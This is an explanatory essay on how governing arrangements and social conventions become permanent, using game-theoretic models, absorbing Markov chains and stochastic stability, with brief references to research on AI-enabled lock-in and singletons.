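# When bad governing arrangements become permanent: game theory, absorbing states and lock-in risk from powerful AI

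## What it means for a governing arrangement to be locked in

A governing arrangement determines who holds power in a society, under which rules, and what each group gets. Monarchies, one-party states, federations and republics are all examples. Most eventually end through war, revolt, reform or the death of someone who held them together. Some last for generations even though many, and occasionally all, of the people living under them would prefer something else. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several explanations for this. Economists and political scientists worked out most of them long before anyone connected them with AI. Roughly, an arrangement is locked in when it has become permanent, or so nearly permanent that the difference hardly matters. People disagree about the exact definition, and a small example makes the disagreements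 easier to see.

### A game with three arrangements

In a simple model of a country, the ruler, the elite (officers and large landowners, say) and the citizens each act as a single decision-maker, or *player*. The three possible arrangements in this model are an autocracy under the ruler, a council of the elite, and a republic in which all three players share power. The arrangement in force at a given time is the *state*, meaning a condition rather than a country. In each period, every player receives a *payoff*, a number that measures how well that player fares by its own standards.

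| State | Ruler | Elite | Citizens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Council | 0 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Republic | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

In the autocracy, the ruler, the elite and the citizens all move at once. The elite and the citizens each obey or defy, and defying lowers a player's payoff by 1 in that period. If both defy, the ruler falls and the country is a republic from the next period on. If only one defies, the guards put down the revolt and it changes nothing. The ruler can stay or resign, and if he resigns with no joint revolt under way, the elite form a council. Under the council, only the elite's choice matters. They can keep power or open the government, which brings in the republic. For simplicity, suppose that a republic lasts once it is founded.

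In a *repeated game*, the players face the same options and payoffs in every period, and the past matters only if they choose to respond to it. The example is a *governance game*, in which the players' choices determine this period's payoffs and also who will decide next period, and by what rule. Players therefore have to weigh future payoffs against present ones. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight they put on next period's payoff relative to this period's. Patient players have a discount factor near 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 2 in every period for ever is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + ... = 20.

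Now suppose that the elite and the citizens always obey and the ruler always stays. Obeying is worth 20 to the elite. If they alone defy once, they get 1 now and return to the same position next period, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. The citizens get 10 if they obey and 9 if they alone defy once. The ruler gets 30 if he stays but only 3 if he resigns, because the council leaves him nothing. No player gains by changing strategy alone, and a set of strategies (complete plans of action) with this property is an *equilibrium*.

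All three would do better in the republic. A joint revolt would raise the elite's payoff from 20 to 37, the citizens' from 10 to 36 and even the ruler's from 30 to 39. The autocracy is thus an *entrenched equilibrium*, meaning that it survives although a feasible alternative is better for many or all of those under it. Joint defiance is also an equilibrium, because elites who are sure that the citizens will revolt gain by joining them. The payoffs alone don't determine which of the two equilibria the country ends up in. If the elite were less patient, with a discount factor below one third, they would not revolt even if they were certain that the citizens would join them.

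The plans in both equilibria depend only on the current state. Maskin and Tirole (2001) gave this idea a general definition in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*. A strategy is *Markov* if it depends only on those parts of the past that still affect the players' options and payoffs. A *Markov perfect equilibrium* is a set of Markov strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone, starting from any situation the game could reach, including situations that never come about. The last requirement excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out. "Defy if the citizens defied last period" is not a Markov strategy in the example, because a crushed revolt leaves the table and the moves unchanged. If crushed revolts did change something, say by killing the only people able to organise the next one, the description of the state would have to include that change.

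Researchers like the Markov restriction partly for convenience, since many dynamic games have a great number of equilibria and the restriction often removes most of them. Maskin and Tirole add that Markov strategies are the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality and respect the principle that bygones are bygones. They also quote the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein's complaint that, in bargaining models with such strategies, a player can demand 60% of the gains for 17 rounds in a row and the other player will still expect a demand of 50% in the next. They reply that Rubinstein is describing players who don't know each other's preferences, and that the version of the concept made for such games lets beliefs change with behaviour. That seems right, but that version still excludes promises and punishments that depend on memory alone. These can also sustain an arrangement, and analysing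 them means dropping the Markov restriction.

### Three grades of permanence

Someone who calls an arrangement stable may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- No one gains by departing alone.
- No group able to act wants to depart.
- No feasible event ends the arrangement.

The first claim is true of the autocracy, but the second is not. The elite and the citizens together could end it within a period, and both would gain, but neither can be sure of the other. If they could meet in secret and trust what they heard, they would remove the ruler by the next period, with no change in anyone's payoffs or weapons.

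Under the council, no change can happen without the elite, and the elite prefer things as they are. Keeping the council is worth 110 to them, while opening the government is worth 47. The citizens would much rather have the republic, but they cannot bring it about, even by meeting in secret. So no group that is able to change the arrangement wants to change it.

The council can still end. Suppose that in each period there is a 5% chance of a failed harvest that empties the treasury, after which the guards go home unpaid and the republic follows. This lowers the value of holding on from 110 to about 88, still far above 47, so the elite's choice stays the same. But the council now lasts only twenty periods on average. The chance per unit of time that the current arrangement ends is its *exit rate*, here 5% per period. If the exit rate were zero, the council would be an *absorbing state*, one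 that is never left once entered. If it were one in a million, the council would be *nearly absorbing*: it can end, but it will probably last a very long time. (The mathematics of such states is the subject of the next section.)

Which events are feasible depends a good deal on what lies outside the arrangement. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists several things that limit the damage when a single state goes bad. Competitors may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may spread to it, and the sight of better-run societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of these would help against a bad *singleton*, the paper's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A council ruling one country among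 many could satisfy the second claim and fail the third for centuries. If the same council ruled the whole world, with the same preferences and internal rules, it might satisfy both.

### Two senses of "undesirable"

The autocracy and the council are both bad, but for different reasons. The autocracy is *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that some feasible alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. Here, the republic is better for all three players, including the ruler. A Pareto-dominated arrangement can persist only if something keeps people from making a change that would hurt none of them, such as mistrust, missing information or the lack of a way to enforce a deal.

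The council, by contrast, yields a total of 12 per period, the same as the republic, but the elite take 11 of it. Suppose that players can transfer payoffs to one another like money, and that the citizens try to compensate the elite for accepting a republic. The elite would need at least 11, which would leave 1 for the ruler and the citizens together. They already have that much under the council, so a bargain would bring them no joint gain. The council is good for those who rule and bad only by an outside standard, such as one that gives more weight to the needs of people who have little. It can last without any failure of coordination or bargaining, because those who could change it are getting what they want.

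The equal totals matter because if the republic yielded 15, the citizens could offer the elite 12 and everyone could come out ahead. If the council survived anyway, a likely reason would be that the elite did not believe the offer, since the citizens could stop paying once they shared power. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that everyone would accept fails because those who will hold power later cannot be bound to keep it. Whether an arrangement is Pareto-dominated therefore depends on which deals count as feasible, and comparing only the arrangements that already have names can easily give the wrong answer.

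The remedies differ as well. Better communication and enforceable contracts might end the autocracy. They would not change the council in its original form, and could strengthen it if the elite used them. The same distinction applies to Bostrom's singleton. Bostrom takes all singletons to share only one property, the ability to solve global coordination problems, so a singleton should be good at escaping traps that hurt everyone. That ability does not make it good by an outside standard, and Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

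### Competing definitions of lock-in

The word "lock-in" has a longer history in economics, but its use for whole civilisations comes mostly from people who think about the very long run and about AI. The most careful definition is probably in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which examines whether AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human would make extremely durable institutions possible. *AGI and Lock-in* defines an important feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature would turn out, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial chance after it. The uncertainty is that of a hypothetical observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still cannot predict things like next year's weather.

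This definition works well for sudden events such as human extinction and less well for slow ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a dominant group that first makes its rule safe for a few decades, then for a few hundred years, and grows surer of its values along the way. Those values may become extremely stable without lock-in happening at any clear point. Finnveden and colleagues also admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix someone's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that is unlikely to change its mind but remains willing to. The definition can also give an odd date for lock-in, because uncertainty may drop before the arrangement begins. If a well-informed observer could see the council coming a century ahead, its founding would resolve no uncertainty, and the lock-in would date from when the council became foreseeable.

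Ord's *The precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future, gives an older definition, in which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Ord counts extinction, a collapse without recovery and a lasting dystopia as ways of getting locked into a bad set of futures. But whether a change is impossible depends on who is trying to make it. The elite could end the council whenever they liked, while the citizens cannot end it at all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject Ord's wording for this reason, and they are concerned with a harder case than a stubborn elite, that of an agent built to disprefer certain changes. If an AI administrator had every power needed to rewrite a constitution but was built never to want to, it would be hard to say whether that constitution was almost impossible to change.

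Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021), which came two years before the joint report, takes a narrower approach, in which values are locked in if an AI singleton holds them and they do not change over time. The second condition is needed because a democratic world republic would also be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, and it might change its policies at every election. But some outcomes look locked in even though nobody is in charge. In one example from *AGI and Lock-in*, many independent groups send out waves of space colonists in different directions, after which global coordination is permanently impossible. In another, from Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"*, advanced societies compete militarily for ever, and the pressure of that competition fills the galaxy with whichever beings are most aggressive and hardest-working. That outcome is predictable and lasting, but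 no one chose it or controls it. Karnofsky distinguishes it from lock-in, which for him is about things like who is in power or which ideology dominates, but he thinks it could matter as much.

From here on, *lock-in* means entry into an absorbing or nearly absorbing state that fixes an important feature of the future that was open before. This definition keeps the idea of a narrowing future, but it depends on how likely a change is rather than on who could make one. The council is locked in if its exit rate is close enough to zero, even though the elite could open it tomorrow, and the same goes for the constitution with its unwilling administrator. Karnofsky's endless competition also counts, with the rivalry itself as the arrangement. In the gradual case, the exit rate falls over decades or centuries, so lock-in has no exact date.

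How long an arrangement must last to count as locked in is partly a matter of taste. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman look for at least millions of years, Karnofsky speaks of billions, and *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on routes to lock-in whose author concedes its definition is a bit vague, starts at centuries. Stating an exit rate, the chance per year that the arrangement ends, avoids having to pick a threshold. Rates of one in 300 and one in ten million are both low, but if they stay constant, the first implies an average duration of about 300 years and the second about ten million.

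Lock-in in this sense is not necessarily bad. Both the rash decision and the thoughtful society's settled view can qualify, and which of them is worth preventing is a separate question. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it might be good to make some basic human rights very durable, or to build institutions that can be changed only by a few endorsed means, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Voters in such an institution could still change its policies, even though the rule that voters decide would be locked in.

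## When a system must end in a state it cannot leave

The landowners' council had a 5% chance of ending in any period because of the harvest, and that chance would be the same after a hundred periods in power as in the first. A process like this is a *Markov chain*. It moves among a set of states in steps, and the chance of each move depends only on the present state. This is a crude description of politics, but it lets us calculate with a little arithmetic how long an open society would last on average and the chances of the various ways it could end.

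### From open to entrenched

Suppose a society can be in one of three states. It is open when power changes hands under agreed rules, contested when some faction is trying to make itself impossible to remove, and entrenched when that faction has succeeded. Each step in the model lasts a decade. The chances below are illustrations, not estimates.

| From | To open | To contested | To entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|
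| Open | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Contested | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Entrenched | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table is the chain's *transition matrix*. The 1 in the bottom row makes entrenchment absorbing. The open and contested states are *transient* because the society will eventually leave them for good, though it may return to them many times first.

An open society needs at least two decades to become entrenched, and the chance that it happens in exactly two is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The chance that it happens within a century is about 15%. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, an online textbook chapter, gives a shortcut for calculating over the whole future. The method uses Q, the part of the matrix that covers moves between transient states, which here has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6). Raising Q to the nth power gives the chance of being in each transient state after n decades. Adding up these chances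 over all n gives the expected number of decades in each state, because a 40% chance of being open in some decade adds 0.4 to the expected number of open decades.

Just as the ordinary series 1 + x + x² + ... equals 1/(1 − x), the sum I + Q + Q² + ... equals (I − Q)⁻¹, the inverse of I − Q, where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This inverse is called the *fundamental matrix*, N. In the example, I − Q has rows (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.3, 0.4). Inverting a two-by-two matrix means swapping the diagonal entries, changing the signs of the other two, and dividing every entry by the determinant, which here is 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.01.

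| Starting state | Expected decades open | Expected decades contested | Expected decades before entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Contested | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The result is easy to check by hand. An open spell lasts ten decades on average and a contest two and a half. Three contests in four end with a return to openness, so an open society goes through four contests on average, counting the one it loses. That makes 40 decades open and 10 contested, or 50 in all. This average somewhat overstates how long a typical society lasts, because a few last much longer and raise the mean. Half become entrenched within about 35 decades.

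If the chain has several absorbing states, the same matrix gives the chance of ending in each. Suppose that an open society also has a 1% chance per decade of adopting a protected constitution that no faction can ever overturn, and that its chance of staying open falls to 0.89. On average, it now spends 28.6 decades open and 7.1 contested. Multiplying each figure by the chance per decade of absorption from that state gives 28.6 × 0.01 ≈ 29% for the protected constitution and 7.1 × 0.1 ≈ 71% for the entrenched faction. (In matrix form this is N times R, where R holds the one-step chances of moving from each transient state to each absorbing one.) The constitution's total chance is this high, despite being only 1% per decade, because the society spends four times as long open as contested.

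Doubling that 1% to 2% raises the constitution's share to 44%. Halving both chances of absorption instead lengthens the expected wait from 36 decades to 67 but lowers the constitution's share only slightly, to 26%. So delay by itself hardly changes the odds in this model, though it helps if someone uses the extra time to change those chances.

### When the entrenched state has an exit

If entrenchment in the original three-state model is only nearly absorbing, it has a small chance each decade of breaking down and making the society contested again. No state is then permanent, so we can instead ask what share of time the society spends in each one over the long run. For many chains, this share doesn't depend on the starting state. In a weather example from the textbook chapter *Markov Chains*, the forecast for six days ahead is the same to three decimal places whether today is rainy, fine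 or snowy.

With an exit chance of 0.001 per decade, entrenchment lasts 1,000 decades on average. A contested society then takes 40 decades on average to become entrenched again, as in the table, so it is entrenched for 1,000 of every 1,040 decades, or about 96% of the time. With an exit chance of 0.05, entrenchment lasts 20 decades on average and takes up 20 of every 60, or about 33%. The society spends most of its time outside entrenchment only if the exit chance is above 0.025 per decade. A nearly absorbing state can therefore matter almost as much as an absorbing one. Whether a state is nearly absorbing in practice depends on how long it lasts compared with how long the society takes to return to it.

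The two cases do differ in one respect. If there are several absorbing states, whichever comes first lasts for ever. If all of them have exits, the first one matters less and less, and durability decides how much time the society spends in each. Suppose that two kinds of entrenched regime are equally likely to arise, and that one lasts 1,000 decades on average and the other 100. In the long run the society will spend about 85% of its time under the more durable regime and 8% under the other. Nothing in the calculation makes the durable one better to live under. (It also takes tens of thousands of years for these shares to emerge, and it would be surprising if the chances stayed the same for that long.)

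### Why absorption is certain, and when it isn't

A finite chain with fixed chances, in which some absorbing state can be reached from every state, ends up in an absorbing state with probability 1. LibreTexts proves this by finding, for each transient state, the smallest number of steps to absorption and the chance of not being absorbed in that many steps. In the example, an open society needs at least two decades to become entrenched and has a 0.99 chance of not doing so in that time. A contested society needs at least one decade and has a 0.9 chance of not becoming entrenched in it. So wherever the society starts, its chance of avoiding entrenchment for two decades is at most 0.99. For four decades the chance is at most 0.99², and this upper bound approaches zero as the number of decades grows.

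The theorem does not specify when the system will reach the absorbing state. *A generalized framework for performance-based earthquake engineering* (2026), which models how structures are damaged and recover, has the same limitation. Collapse is the absorbing state in that model, so the long-run distribution puts all the probability on collapse and gives no information about how a structure performs before then. The paper therefore studies what happens before absorption, and most of the interesting differences between societies would also be found in that period.

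The proof uses the assumption of finitely many states when it takes the worst case over all of them. For example, a society might stand on a ladder of security, where each decade it climbs one rung with probability two thirds or slips one rung with probability one third. If it slips off the bottom rung, it is entrenched for ever. If the ladder has no top, a society starting on the bottom rung has only a 50% chance of ever falling off, even though it could eventually fall off from any rung. If the ladder has ten rungs, and a society on the top rung stays put instead of climbing, then one starting on the bottom rung is certain to fall off eventually, but this takes about 3,100 decades on average. Each further rung roughly doubles that average.

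Bostrom, discussing cyclical views of history in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), suggests that it may not matter much whether the real world has infinitely many states, because even an infinite system may have only finitely many that anyone could tell apart. That may be right for recurrence, but it creates a different problem for absorption, since states that look alike can carry different risks. Someone who couldn't see the rungs would see a single state, "open", in which the risk of entrenchment falls over time as the surviving societies climb. The number of states would be finite, but the chances of moving between them would no longer be fixed.

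Falling chances of absorption are the more important exception. With a constant yearly risk of 1%, the chance of avoiding absorption is 37% after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by 2% of its current value every year, to 0.98%, then 0.96%, the yearly risks add up to 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, and the chance of never being absorbed is about e^−0.5, or 61%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the general condition for risks that vary over time, which is that permanent survival has a positive probability if and only if the cumulative risk is finite. The paper is about human extinction and equally complete, permanent losses of welfare, but the same mathematics applies to any absorbing state.

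Absorption can be certain even if the yearly risk approaches zero. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit and absorption is certain. Yet the sum grows so slowly that about 87% of societies would still have avoided it after a million years. An absorption that is proven to happen eventually can therefore be very unlikely within any period that people plan for.

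*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008), a paper on what it would take for anything to last for ever, expresses falling risks in "years at risk", the number of years at the initial risk that would be as dangerous as the entire future. For the path that starts at 1% and falls by 2% a year, this is 50 years. The paper also shows how redundancy can produce falling risks. Suppose a hard drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year. An owner who starts with one drive, adds another every year and rebuilds the failed ones from the survivors has a 29% chance of keeping the data for ever. But this requires the drives to fail independently. Any constant chance of losing all of them together, however small, reduces the chance of keeping the data for ever to zero.

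A world of many countries is similar if open societies can help restore entrenched ones and no single event can entrench every country. The second condition matters a good deal. On the path with a 61% chance of permanent escape, an additional constant risk of 0.01% a year would make absorption certain, although the societies that would otherwise have escaped would still last about 10,000 years on average.

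### The argument for eventual stability

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply this reasoning to civilisation as a whole. They argue that if there is a fixed probability of entering a stable state every year, we should expect societies to end up in one over long enough periods. Bostrom makes an earlier version of the argument in *The Future of Humanity*. He considers a humanity that keeps collapsing and rebuilding, and notes that an endless cycle would need a finely balanced mechanism, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill everyone. He expects the cycle to end eventually in extinction, a stable and sustainable global civilisation, or a transformation into some "posthuman" condition.

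The argument from a fixed yearly chance is correct as a conditional claim, but the yearly chance of lock-in may not be fixed. It could fall because societies learn to defend themselves, or because the period in which anyone could seize control turns out to be short. Finnveden and colleagues answer that if many stable states seem fairly likely today, and all of them later become permanently very unlikely, then something must be keeping the risk down, which means at least some minimal stabilisation has already taken place.

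This answer seems right but weakens the conclusion. The minimal stabilisation could consist only of reliable safeguards against any group taking permanent control, while laws, beliefs and ways of life keep changing for ever. Someone who hears that society will "eventually stabilise" probably imagines much more than that. On the ladder without a top, some societies climb out of danger by luck, so escaping doesn't require a plan.

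The argument shows that a society facing a constant risk of lock-in can't avoid it for ever, but it doesn't show when lock-in will happen. A yearly chance of one in a thousand makes lock-in more likely than not within 700 years, while at one in a million that takes hundreds of thousands of years. More importantly, the argument doesn't show *which* stable state the society will enter. Both societies in the earlier example were certain to stabilise, and the 29% for the protected constitution and the 71% for the entrenched faction came from the chances of entering each state. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't claim otherwise, and they allow that the future may not depend much on early events, since most people might come to similar views after long reflection. Knowing that a society will eventually stabilise is little help in deciding what to do without some idea of which stable states are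 easy to enter.

The duration of the final state is uncertain too. *Until the stars burn out*, a LessWrong essay about AI systems that lock in some state of affairs, argues that such a state might end long before the universe stops being habitable. The essay gives a 50% range of one in a trillion to one in 100,000 for the yearly chance of ending, though its author calls the lower figure something of a wild guess. The average duration would then be anywhere from 100,000 years to a trillion years, which is too wide a range to be much use. The more useful observation is that an arrangement may end because whoever controls it prefers something else. A more capable ruler would be better at preventing accidents but might also find better ways to get what it wants, so greater capability need not lower the yearly chance of ending.

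### The choices behind the chances

In a governance game, most of the probabilities in a transition matrix depend on what the players decide, even though the matrix lists them as fixed numbers. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner chooses how much of the feasible consumption to give up for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x, between 0 and 1, is the share of feasible consumption that people actually enjoy. If x stays fixed, the risk grows with technology and catastrophe is certain. But the model assumes that β is larger than α, so lowering x can more than offset the added risk while consumption still rises.

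Suppose α is 1, β is 2, and the planner lets x shrink in proportion to A^−0.75. The risk then falls in proportion to A^−0.5, while consumption, A times x, grows in proportion to A^0.25. With steady technological growth, the cumulative risk is finite, so society has a positive chance of surviving forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a planner, even one who discounts the future, will choose a path like this if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people grow richer. But the result assumes a planner who cares about the whole society, and a ruling faction deciding whether to become permanent may well want the risk to rise.

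The council shows why it is dangerous to base a policy on a matrix alone. Its exit chance is only 5% because the elite choose to hold on. If their payoff in the republic rises from 4 to 10, holding on still pays better, so the exit chance stays at 5%. If the payoff rises to 12, the elite open the government at once and the exit chance jumps to 100%. Even very accurate measurements of the exit chance, taken as the payoff rose from 4 to 10, would have given no warning of the jump. Historical exit rates, which a later section examines, have the same weakness when the conditions that produced them change.

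The chances can also depend on one another. Reducing the exit chance from 0.05 to 0.001 raised the long-run share of entrenchment from 33% to 96%, assuming everything else stayed the same. But a faction that expects to rule for 10,000 years instead of 200 has more to gain from winning a contest, and its opponents have more to lose. Both might fight harder, and the 0.1 chance that a contest ends in entrenchment could rise or fall. Working out which would require modeling the contest as a game in which the players' moves set the chances. A later section covers such games with absorbing states.

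Even full knowledge of the payoffs isn't enough to tell whether the autocracy is absorbing, because its two equilibria produce different transition matrices. The autocracy is absorbing in one and ends at once in the other.

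## Bad conventions that no one can leave alone

Like the autocracy, many ordinary arrangements have more than one equilibrium, although no ruler or guards hold them in place. People drive on the left because others do, and they take their disputes to a particular court because the other side will turn up there. A *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that each person follows because most others do, and a bad one can be an entrenched equilibrium.

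*Changing the Game* (Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman, 2026) includes an example with the right payoffs for this. Suppose traders meet in random pairs and can each rely on an old court or a new one. The table gives a trader's own payoff.

| Own choice | Partner uses the old court | Partner uses the new court |
|---|---|---|
| Old court | 3 | 0 |
| New court | 1 | 5 |

Each trader gets 3 if everyone uses the old court and 5 if everyone uses the new one. But a trader who switches alone drops from 3 to 1. When a share p of the population uses the new court, staying with the old one is worth 3(1 − p) on average and switching is worth (1 − p) + 5p, or 1 + 4p. The two are equal at p = 2/7, about 29%. Below that share, each trader does better by staying, even if every trader knows that the new court is better and that the others know it too.

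### Leaving by mistake

If the traders always chose the better reply to what the population did last period, both conventions would be absorbing. In 1990, the game theorists Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed that such models should include small random disturbances. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and a separate paper by Young the same year showed how rare errors affect conventions.

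In the simplest version, each trader sees what share of the whole population used each court last period and picks the better reply, but with a small probability does the opposite. This "error" might be a slip, an experiment, or the behaviour of a newcomer who doesn't know the local custom. The number of people using the new court then follows a Markov chain with no absorbing state, because enough simultaneous errors can move the population from either convention to the other. If too few people err, the existing convention remains the better reply, and everyone who doesn't err follows it in the next period.

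With independent errors at a rate of 5%, the size of the population makes an enormous difference.

| People | Errors needed to leave the old court | Chance per period | Average wait, in periods | Errors needed to leave the new court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.2% | 87 | 8 |
| 30 | 9 | 1 in 94,000 | 94,000 | 22 |
| 100 | 29 | 7 in 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 72 |

If a period lasted a day, ten people would switch to the new court within a few months, but a hundred people would need about 400 billion years. Every ten additional people multiply the wait by about 20, because more people must happen to switch at the same time.

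The chance that eight people in ten err together is only about 1.6 in a billion, so the small group would spend roughly seven million periods at the new court for every one at the old. A convention is *stochastically stable* if it keeps a positive share of the time as the error rate goes to zero, and here only the new court qualifies. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), which studies players with different attitudes to risk, gives a general form of the comparison. For small noise η, the ratio of the time spent at one convention to the time spent at another is roughly exp((c₁ − c₂)/η), where c₁ and c₂ measure how hard each one is to leave. Because the exponent is divided by η, even a modest difference between c₁ and c₂ produces a huge difference in time.

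The convention that is harder to leave need not be the better one. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) uses a game in which two people who both choose a demanding option get 8 each and two who both choose a safe option get 6 each. If they choose differently, the safe player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The safe option is *risk-dominant*, meaning it is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either option, because it yields 5 on average and the demanding option yields 4. The safe option becomes the better reply once 40% of the population uses it, while the demanding option needs 60%. In a population of 101, it takes 40 errors to move from the demanding convention to the safe one and 60 to move back. So in the long run the population will mostly be at the safe convention, which is the worse one, even though no one rules the population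 and no one gains from keeping it there.

The long-run prediction becomes precise only as errors become very rare, which is also when the waits become longest. Weidenholzer's survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (2010) repeats an example from Kandori and colleagues about the QWERTY keyboard. Even if a better layout would win eventually, independent mistakes by millions of typists won't bring it about in any reasonable time. For a large population, the basic model's practical prediction is that whatever convention history has produced will stay.

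### What shortens the wait

The basic model assumes that anyone may deal with anyone. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) studies people who deal only with those near them. Suppose the hundred traders form a ring and each trades only with the two beside them. A trader with one neighbour at each court gets 3 on average from the new court and 1.5 from the old, so one neighbour at the new court is enough to make switching worthwhile. If two adjacent traders err at once, each has a reason to stay at the new court, and the traders on either side have a reason to join them. The chance that some adjacent pair errs in a given period is about 21%. When everyone deals with everyone, the chance of enough errors to start a switch is 7 in 10¹⁵. Once a pair has switched, the new court gains one trader on each side per period and reaches everyone in about 50 periods.

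This wait doesn't depend on the size of the population, because only a small group ever has to make mistakes at the same time. But the convention that spreads this way is the risk-dominant one. In the game with payoffs of 8 and 6, caution would spread around the ring from a cluster of cautious people and replace the better convention. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* reports an experiment that fits this prediction. People arranged around a circle with overlapping neighbourhoods settled on the higher-paying equilibrium less often than people in closed groups, who dealt only with one another.

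Freedom to move can favour the better convention. Weidenholzer describes models in which people choose both where to live and what to do. Someone surrounded by cautious neighbours can leave for a place where the better convention holds, and the places with worse conventions empty out. If some places have limited room, though, part of the population may get stuck with the worse convention. Moving doesn't help if the same convention covers the whole world.

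Whether the errors are independent probably matters more than any of this. Suppose the hundred traders all deal with one another again and err at 5%, but once in a hundred periods a scandal at the old court gives each of them a 40% chance of trying the new one. In such a period, more than 29 of them almost always switch. The average wait falls from 1.4 × 10¹⁴ periods to about 100, even though the scandal doesn't change the payoffs. The redundant hard drives in the last section had the same weakness. Estimates of how long a convention will last are worth little if they assume independent errors in a society where people watch the same news.

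The model also assumes that people always choose the better reply unless they make an error. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (2008) points out that if replies are partly random, a single deviation can start a population moving away from a convention, because others may switch by chance before the new option becomes the better reply.

### Who makes the errors

Bergin and Lipman challenge the theory on different grounds. Kandori and colleagues gave everyone the same error rate in every state, but people probably experiment less when things are going well, since someone already getting the highest payoff in the game has little reason to try something else. Suppose the error rate is ε in the poor convention and ε² in the good one, say 5% and 0.25%. In the population of 101, leaving the poor convention still takes 60 errors. Leaving the good one takes 40, but each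 is as improbable as two ordinary errors, so the total is equivalent to 80 and the good convention is now the one that lasts.

For a large population in this game, the result reverses if the error rate in the good convention is ε raised to any power above 3/2. It isn't enough for people there to err a tenth as often, because constant factors stop mattering as ε goes to zero. Bergin and Lipman prove a more damaging general result. For any long-run prediction that the model allows without errors, there are small state-dependent error rates that bring the model with errors arbitrarily close to it. Errors therefore can't select a convention without an assumption about who errs, where and how often, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

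People who break with a convention plausibly often mean to. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, allow only deviations towards arrangements that would leave the deviator better off if they became established. The cases that Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) have in mind in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* include bus seating in the segregated American South. Black passengers who took the first free seat probably did so on purpose.

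In a simple example, two groups, rich and poor, must agree on a contract or get nothing. Equal terms give each side 5. Unequal terms give the rich 7 and the poor 2, so the total is 1 lower. Neither contract is Pareto-dominated, since the rich prefer 7 to 5, and in this respect the unequal terms resemble the landowners' council more than the autocracy. If errors are purely random and the groups are the same size, the easiest way out of the unequal terms is for 2/7 of the rich to offer equal terms by mistake, after which the poor do better to accept. The easiest way out of the equal terms requires a larger share, 5/12 of the poor, to accept unequal terms by mistake. Equal terms therefore last longer, but the reason is odd, because it depends on the rich repeatedly making mistakes against their own interest.

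Now suppose that only people who would gain from a change deviate. The poor can end the unequal terms if 7/12 of them refuse to accept less than 5, and the rich can end the equal terms if 5/7 of them insist on 7. If the groups are the same size, equality is still more durable. But if there are 100 poor people and 20 rich, ending the unequal terms takes 59 poor people refusing at the same time, while ending the equal terms takes only 15 rich people insisting on more. The unequal and wasteful convention is then the more durable one, because its victims are so numerous. Hwang and colleagues prove that this happens in general when deviations are sufficiently intentional and the poor sufficiently outnumber the rich. It can happen without a law, an army or an elite that acts together.

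Intentions also alter the outcome when the groups can choose among many possible splits. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* recounts Young's result that random errors favour a norm close to the split that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Naidu and colleagues find that when deviations are intentional, the norm is instead the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

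The weakest assumption behind the result about large groups is that dissenters act independently. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real dissent is likely to be at least weakly correlated, and successful movements of the poor usually had meetings and leaders. Organisation would remove much of the disadvantage of being the larger group. The model is most convincing for customs that people contest one encounter at a time, such as forms of address or the division of housework.

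Laboratory evidence supports the idea that people depart from a convention more often when they would prefer a different one. Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and Neary (2016) in which subjects departed from their best reply 2.25% of the time when it was also the option they preferred, and 20.85% of the time when it wasn't. If the hundred traders departed from the old court at the higher rate, they would have about a 3% chance per period of reaching the 29 departures they need, so the wait would be around 30 periods. At a 5% departure rate the convention would outlast the Sun, but at 21% it would be gone within a generation, even if each period were a year.

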